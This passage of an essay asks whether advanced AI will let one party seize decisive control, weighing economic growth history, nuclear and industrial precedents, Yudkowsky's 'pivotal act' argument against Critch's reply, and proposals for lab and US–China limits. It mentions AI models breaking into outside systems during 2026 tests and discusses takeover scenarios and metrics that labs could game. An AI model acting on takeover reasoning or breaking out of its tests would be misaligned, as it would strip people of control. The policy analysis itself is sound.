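Hanson's best reply was to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. Yudkowsky held that the largest changes come when something improves the process of improvement itself, as sex did for evolution and science did for human thought. Hanson pointed out that writing probably did not cause farming, and that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He asked why such an innovation should be expected to cause the next great acceleration if such innovations had not caused the earlier ones. Yudkowsky answered that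 growth in population or output was a poor measure of how fast improvement was happening, which may be true but makes his theory harder to test.

Hanson put the chance below 1% that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson expected copies of human brains to come first, and Yudkowsky expected hand-written programs. Both were wrong, because developers train today's AI on enormous amounts of data. Reasoning from causes can therefore go wrong as easily as reasoning from precedents if it concerns a kind of machine that nobody ends up building.

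### Whether first movers gain less each time

Hanson's case against a decisive actor relied on a trend across several transitions. In a June 2008 blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*, he wrote that the first to adopt each new mode of growth gained an advantage, but a smaller one each time. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he noted that one form of life seems to have eliminated all others, while the gains from farming and industry were much less unequal.

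Hanson concludes that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". One reason is that a head start now covers fewer generations. He assumes that a head start lasts for a fixed fraction of the time the economy takes to double. If a generation is 25 years, the farming economy took about 36 generations to double, but the industrial economy takes less than one. People also share information better than they used to, so a new idea can spread without its inventors' descendants displacing everyone else. Finally, regions depend on one another more. Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained much more relative to outsiders.

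The argument about generations could reverse with AI. Hanson acknowledges that it depends on how long a generation lasts, and a company with spare chips can copy an AI model in minutes. He calls the other two trends robust, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports him. The leading laboratories' public models are only weeks apart, and American companies still depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. But a laboratory that hid its best work, or a country whose robots could make everything it needed, would be an exception to both trends.

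### A precedent for a much faster change

Hanson's growth figures make industrialization a strange precedent for anyone who expects a gradual transition. The table shows the estimates from his IEEE Spectrum article. The hunting and gathering figure measures population, and the others measure world output.

| Era | Time to double | Speedup over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | no estimate |
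| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Next era, if the pattern continues | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times |

If the next transition were as gradual as the industrial one, relative to the growth rates involved, world output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. Over the following two years, it might grow a million-fold. Someone who treats the Industrial Revolution as a typical transition should therefore expect the next one to take about five years instead of a century. Christiano's slogan allows for this, but anyone who hopes the AI transition will take as long as industrialization did has to explain why the division of power would repeat but the growth pattern would not.

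The exact forecast is fragile. Speeding up a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 times gives three weeks to three months, which is longer than Hanson's range. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson had fitted two models to the same 54 estimates of world output. His preferred model put the doubling time of industry at 6.3 years once the transition is complete, and implied a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The other model fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it split industrialization into two smaller accelerations, around 1730 and 1903. Its forecasts ranged from about 18 days to four years, so the result depends heavily on whether the Industrial Revolution was one event or two.

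It may not have been a separate event at all. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes world output since 10,000 BCE with a single accelerating process. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, the growth rate at any moment is

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

where Y is world output, s is a constant, and B sets how strongly size affects growth. If B were zero, growth would be steady. Davidson's model of one country outgrowing the rest sets B at 1. Roodman estimates it at 0.55, so each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Plotted this way, the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations".

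In Roodman's fitted model, output reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman does not take this literally, because infinite output is physically impossible and American output per head has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. The more modest conclusion is that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. If Roodman is right, there is no distinct class of "transitions" from which to draw lessons about power. The curve describes only total output, so it is compatible with any division of that output.

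Similar extrapolations have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to 2,000 years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The historian Henry Adams had earlier extrapolated from the growth of coal mining. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that he expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Both dates had passed by December 2026.

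### Farmers and hunters

Farming began about 10,000 years ago, when there were roughly 4 million people. Farming communities grew about 250 times as fast as hunting ones and soon, by prehistoric standards, made up most of the world's population. Once farmers were a tenth of the population, the difference in growth rates alone would have made them the majority in about 3,000 years. If an AI-run economy started with a tenth of world output and doubled every month while the rest did not grow, it would overtake the rest in just over three months.

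No farming community directed the shift from hunting to farming, or could have, because farming arose separately in several parts of the world and took millennia to spread. But hunters lost most of their land whether or not they wanted the change. This precedent suggests that people who keep to an older way of life can lose control of their future even when there is no decisive actor, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

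The choice between farming and industry as precedents depends partly on whether AI will mostly help people or compete with them. In Hanson's preferred model, farming replaced hunting abruptly, which he thinks makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. Industry grew more smoothly alongside farming. Better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial technology improved farms. Industry is the closer match if AI makes most workers more valuable, while farming is closer if AI does their jobs and its owners bid against them for land and energy.

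The spread of farming is weak evidence that no single party will control AI. Farmers could multiply only as fast as they could raise children and clear land, so no group could get far ahead of all the others within one ruler's lifetime. But a company with enough chips could add a million AI workers in a day.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky doubted that population was the right thing to measure, arguing that a hundred times as many people probably did not produce a hundred times as much useful thought. He gave more weight to what farming led to, such as writing, which grew out of records of debt, and cities, where some people could spend their lives on one subject. AI would add to the world's thinking directly, so the effects that farming took thousands of years to produce might come first.

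### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Of these precedents, this is the closest a single party came to being a decisive actor.

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued in 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy the nuclear facilities of any country it was not firmly allied with before that country could build a bomb. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

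President Truman's government tried to negotiate. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed an international body that would control uranium and other raw materials for bombs and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this to the United Nations, with penalties that no state could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Negotiations had effectively failed by the end of 1946, and less than three years later the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers tend to treat the plan's failure as a warning. One explanation for the failure is that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make the American advantage permanent.

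The episode shows that one state can lead all others in a technology that looks decisive and still not dominate them. But the reasons the United States didn't dominate were particular to the time. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, the Soviet army was strong enough to threaten Western Europe, and American voters wanted their soldiers home. With several hundred bombs and a more aggressive president, the result might have been different. The outcome depended heavily on American choices, which is evidence that the United States had a kind of power nobody had during industrialization.

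*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord expects important ideas to leak and rivals to stay close behind, even if AI laboratories had the security of Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. The Soviet case supports this, but the American monopoly still lasted four years, long enough for Americans to consider a preventive war. If progress in AI runs 10 to 100 times as fast, an equivalent monopoly would last between two weeks and five months.

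The atomic bomb also differs from AI in other ways, which don't all support the same conclusion. Advanced AI could design better AI, earn money or govern a city, none of which a bomb can do, so a monopoly on it could be worth far more to its holder. A stolen AI model is also easier to copy than a bomb, which takes rare materials and huge plants to build. And in 1945 no country besides the United States was close to having a bomb, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar quality.

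### How much a few cases can show

No single party controlled the spread of farming, industrialization, or the world after 1945. Farming spread too slowly and too widely for anyone to direct, the industrial powers balanced one another, and the United States held back until it lost its nuclear monopoly. Several analogies that lead to the same conclusion usually strengthen it, but by Hesse's standard these add little support to one another, because the same result had a different cause each time.

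The choice of cases also affects the answer. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear weapons for its risks, the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects, and earlier computing for its continuity with the past. It concludes that disruptive changes have always become governable in the end. One of its examples is the movement of people, crops and diseases between continents after 1492, which it describes as "absorbed within evolving state and market dynamics". But Spain conquered the Aztec and Inca states with the help of local allies and European diseases, which made it a decisive actor for their rulers and many of their subjects.

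Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society largely because they interpret the history of technology differently, rather than because they disagree about the technology itself. If so, citing more precedents may not change many minds.

It should not change them much anyway, as a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible frequency of great transitions producing a decisive actor as equally likely. After n transitions without one, the chance that the next will have one is 1/(n + 2). Industrialization alone reduces that chance from 50% to about 33%. Three such cases reduce it to 20%, and a fourth would reduce it only to about 17%. Getting below 1%, the figure Hanson gave for his narrower scenario, would take 99 cases. Confidence like his has to come from evidence about causes, such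 as how quickly rivals copy a new model and who can buy the chips to run it.

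## Whether a transition without a decisive actor can be steered

Suppose the same causes apply to AI, so knowledge keeps spreading, rivals stay close, and nobody can take control. People might still be able to influence how the transition turns out, as some did during industrialization.

### The Englishman of 1780

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialization to go well, and doubted that the man could have done much that would foreseeably affect the world today. He thought the same of people who did early work on electricity, steel or the wheel. A technology can therefore transform the world and still leave individuals little influence over the result.

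Garfinkel uses "leverage" to mean finding something that could turn out well or badly, and that is likely to stay good or bad far into the future in a way people can foresee. His argument works only if early industrialization offered no leverage and AI resembles it in this respect. He pointed out that decisions rarely last. The major religions have endured for thousands of years, but he found few other choices that had lasted even for hundreds, and he did not expect irreversible decisions about AI any time soon. He still thought AI safety and governance more promising than most ways of improving the distant future, partly because probably fewer than a hundred people were working on them with that aim.

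This standard is very demanding. A law that kept a generation of children out of the mills would fail it unless it also made the world different today. Someone who cared about the next fifty years could have found more to do, though probably not as early as 1780. Arkwright's first water-powered mill was then nine years old, and hardly anyone could have predicted the worst effects of factories.

### The Factory Acts

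In 1802 Parliament passed the first act limiting working hours in cotton mills. The mill-owner Sir Robert Peel proposed it, and it protected only apprentices. An act of 1819 banned children under nine from working in cotton mills. Many mill-owners ignored both acts, which left enforcement to local magistrates. In 1833 Parliament extended the ban to most textile mills and appointed four paid inspectors with the right to enter them.

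The campaign had many leaders. Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire land agent, drew attention to child labour in 1830 with a letter to a newspaper. Workers formed committees to demand shorter hours, and Lord Ashley and the cotton manufacturer John Fielden took up their cause in Parliament. In 1847 the campaign won a ten-hour day for women and teenagers. Some mill-owners then used overlapping shifts, which made it very hard for inspectors to tell how long anyone had worked. Parliament responded in 1850 by setting the times of day between which women and teenagers could work.

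You On AI Field Guide's *What the Industrial Revolution Teaches About AI Transitions* counts a 48-year delay between the invention of the power loom in 1785 and the Factory Act of 1833. Few mills used power looms before the 1810s, so 1785 is an early starting date. But Parliament also took 48 years, from 1802 to 1850, to get from its first factory act to a limit on hours that inspectors could enforce.

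The campaigners predicted the immediate effects better than some experts did. The economist Nassau Senior argued in 1837 that mills made their entire net profit in the last hour of the day, so a ten-hour limit would ruin them. The cotton industry kept growing after the Ten Hours Act of 1847. The campaigners' long-run effect is much less clear. Prussia restricted child labour in 1839 and France in 1841, and rising incomes and newer machines were also reducing it. Britain would probably have passed similar laws later without Oastler or Ashley. That supports Garfinkel, although a delay of a few years would have mattered a great deal to the children working at the time.

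Parliament did nothing comparable for the weavers who worked at home on handlooms. It rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report that their real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. In 1819, the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

### Japan after 1868

Japan's leaders acted much faster. In 1868 a group of samurai, mostly from two domains in the south-west, overthrew the shogun's government in the emperor's name. They wanted to escape the unequal treaties that Western powers had imposed on Japan in the 1850s, and they knew what had happened to China. Within five years they had abolished the domains, introduced conscription and compulsory schooling, opened a railway with British engineers and a silk mill with French machinery, and sent many of their own leaders abroad to study Western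 countries.

Many of the state's factories lost money, and the government sold most of them cheaply in the 1880s. Private firms such as the Osaka Spinning Company then led the growth of the cotton industry. But the government achieved its main aim. Western powers gave up their special courts in Japan in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911, 43 years after the new government took power.

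These leaders could foresee more than an Englishman of 1780 because Britain had already industrialized and they could visit it. Even so, Egypt had tried a similar policy and failed. Japan's leaders also did not foresee every consequence of their choices. Their constitution of 1889 made the armed forces answerable to the emperor rather than the cabinet, which helped the military escape civilian control in the 1930s.

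Japan's example is less encouraging for people without power, because the new government was a decisive actor within Japan. It used that position to change Japan's place in industrialization, not how industrialization went elsewhere. A government that is behind in AI could do something similar by studying countries a few months or years ahead, but the leading countries have nobody ahead of them to study.

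### One act or many

The Factory Acts and Japan's reforms both came in steps and left time to correct mistakes. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argues that AI will not allow that time. An AI able to kill everyone has to be safe the first time anyone runs it, because nobody would survive to fix the error. Powerful developers cannot solve this by agreeing to hold back, since chips are everywhere and methods keep improving. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too. Nor does it help if a careful developer builds only weak, safe systems, because a careless one will eventually build a strong system. He concludes that the first developer with this capability must use its AI to stop all the others.

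He uses the example of destroying the world's graphics processors to show how much power this would take, and says he does not advocate doing it. He also rejects the hope of finding a gentler act, because any AI able to stop every other project would be too powerful for weakness alone to make it safe.

Like people who compare AI to industrialization, Yudkowsky expects knowledge to spread and rivals to stay close behind. He disagrees with them about how much a short lead matters, because he thinks the leader's AI could overpower everyone before the others caught up. In late 2026 the leader's rivals look weeks or months behind rather than two years. This makes his fear of many dangerous projects more plausible but his remedy less so, because the leader would have only weeks to act and might not know it was ahead.

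Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, agrees that AI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. He denies that the first developer must therefore attack the rest. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has AI that powerful. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and who can then help bring in regulation.

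Critch also thinks that even planning a pivotal act does harm. An AI company planning one would have to hire people willing to sabotage its competitors, and such people would tend to distrust outsiders and eventually one another. Once they had a powerful weapon, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Competitors would learn of the plan from former employees and race harder out of fear. Critch does want humanity to have ways of shutting down hardware that runs out-of-control AI, but he does not want AI companies to plan to build them.

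Yudkowsky and Critch therefore disagree about what will come before the moment of greatest danger. Yudkowsky thinks weaker systems will teach developers something, but not enough to make the first dangerous attempt safe. Critch assumes warnings will be clear enough to persuade governments and early enough for them to act. One commenter on Critch's essay replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan" and that people who favour pivotal acts doubt that anyone will listen.

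Events in 2026 partly support Critch. AI models broke into outside systems during tests without causing a catastrophe, and developers disclosed the break-ins. By the end of November, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly asked for limits. But the incidents have so far led only to proposals, which have not made anyone safer.

In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky questioned how Critch's alternative would be enforced. He asked who would run the electromagnetic pulse emitters in Critch's "AI immune system", how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He thought the plan sounded less frightening than his own example only because it was vaguer. A country that objected might see little difference between one state able to destroy its computers and twenty states able to do so together. Critch's process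 could therefore end up creating something close to a decisive actor. Critch's best defence is that a process changes the world piece by piece, which gives people a chance to object before it is complete.

If the comparison with industrialization holds, no developer will be strong enough for a pivotal act, and planning one would cause all the harms Critch describes without any benefit. But the danger Yudkowsky describes could remain, and nobody would be able to end it alone.

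### How much one laboratory can slow the race

A world in which nobody can take control is protected from a global dictator, but nobody in it can stop a harmful race. A mill-owner in 1830 who sent children home after eight hours would have had higher costs than his competitors, which is one reason reformers wanted a law that applied to every mill-owner. The same competitive pressure drives the gradual loss of human influence to AI.

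Anthropic has recently tried some restraint. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development.

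The gaps between the laboratories' public models in October show roughly how little one company can delay progress by stopping. If Anthropic had stopped, OpenAI would already have been at the same point. If both had stopped, Google would have reached it in about six weeks, and if all three had stopped, the developers of open-weight models would have needed three or four months. The real delays might be longer, because followers learn from the leaders' products and would have less to copy. Even so, restraint causes a long delay only if nearly everyone close to the frontier takes part.

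### Decades of reform at AI speed

If the AI transition runs 10 to 100 times as fast as industrialization, the 48 years of factory reform would have to fit into between six months and five years. The three years Parliament took to deal with overlapping shifts would shrink to between 11 days and about three and a half months. Congress took seven years to act against the utility holding companies. AI could help governments gather evidence, draft rules and inspect records, but it cannot bring an election forward or make two suspicious governments trust each other.

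Agreements between countries took longer still. Match factories used white phosphorus, which destroyed some workers' jaws. Doctors described the disease in the 1840s, but it took until 1906 for several European states to agree to ban the substance. Britain stayed out of the treaty but passed its own ban two years later. Manufacturers could give up white phosphorus fairly easily because chemists had found a cheap, safer substitute in the 1890s, but a company asked to give up the most capable AI has no equally profitable substitute.

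In all these cases, people suffered for decades while legislators learned what to do. Learning this way could still work for unemployment or unsafe products, though many people would be harmed in the meantime, but it cannot work for a failure that kills everyone or leaves a small group permanently in charge.

In one respect, joint limits on AI would be easier to enforce than limits on the mills were. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, whereas Britain's four inspectors had to cover thousands of mills. The same concentration also makes it easier for one party to take control.

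### Limits that laboratories set for themselves

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. They also credit commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, so their plan has to restrain developers while keeping them in competition.

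The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in six, its perplexity falls to 6. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, with each promising not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

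In a short commentary, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is fair as long as nobody has set a number, because a limit that rises whenever the people setting it feel confident may never stop anyone.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), offering to collaborate and publishing Anthropic's own figures, which laboratories rarely share. But Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Perplexity does not measure what models learn in this stage, so a laboratory could stay under the limit while its models became far more capable,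 much as mill-owners nominally kept to the ten-hour day.

A better measure would still need someone to check it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. These evaluators resemble the factory inspectors of 1833, but the inspectors had a legal right to enter and could bring charges, whereas the company can withdraw the evaluators' access.

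### A deal between two governments

The AI Futures Project wants governments to do the enforcing. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action, which the group calls Plan A, rather than predicting one. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade rather than one year.

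In *A short summary of AI 2040*, America and China declare all their AI computing power and pause training while they negotiate. Training then resumes under joint regulation, and the leading companies have to publish their methods and give outsiders access to their models. The companies keep the weights private because a secret project could use them to race ahead. The scenario assumes that, by default, superintelligence would come only two months after AI that outperforms top human experts. Each country also builds its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips rather than lose them.

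The AI Futures Project considered a complete halt but thought it would plausibly collapse within about a decade, as the START nuclear treaties did after thirty years. It therefore wants to use the time to make AI safe. Even this slower transition would be extremely fast. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

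No one can stop alone, and Plan A addresses this by letting each government slow down without fearing that the other is racing ahead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see what everyone was doing, but contains no procedure for deciding what to allow. If one side dislikes the other's research, the scenario's answer is "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it." The American and Soviet governments also talked in 1946, about controlling atomic weapons, and could not agree on who should give up what first.

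The scenario's schedule is another weakness. It still has the United States well ahead of China in 2029, but the AI Futures Project now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A government that waited for the conditions the scenario describes might start negotiating too late. The project also expects the leading AI companies to oppose the deal strongly, and the United States would have to overrule them just when its lead was most valuable.

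Some people would sacrifice even more for a longer delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example treaty. It admits that the treaty would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets, but argues that racing would be worse.

Plan A would be a pivotal process, with two governments and many companies each doing a part. But American and Chinese companies together owned at least three-quarters of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the American and Chinese governments kept such an agreement, they could together decide how capable anyone's AI might become, and a country such as Kenya would have to accept their decision.
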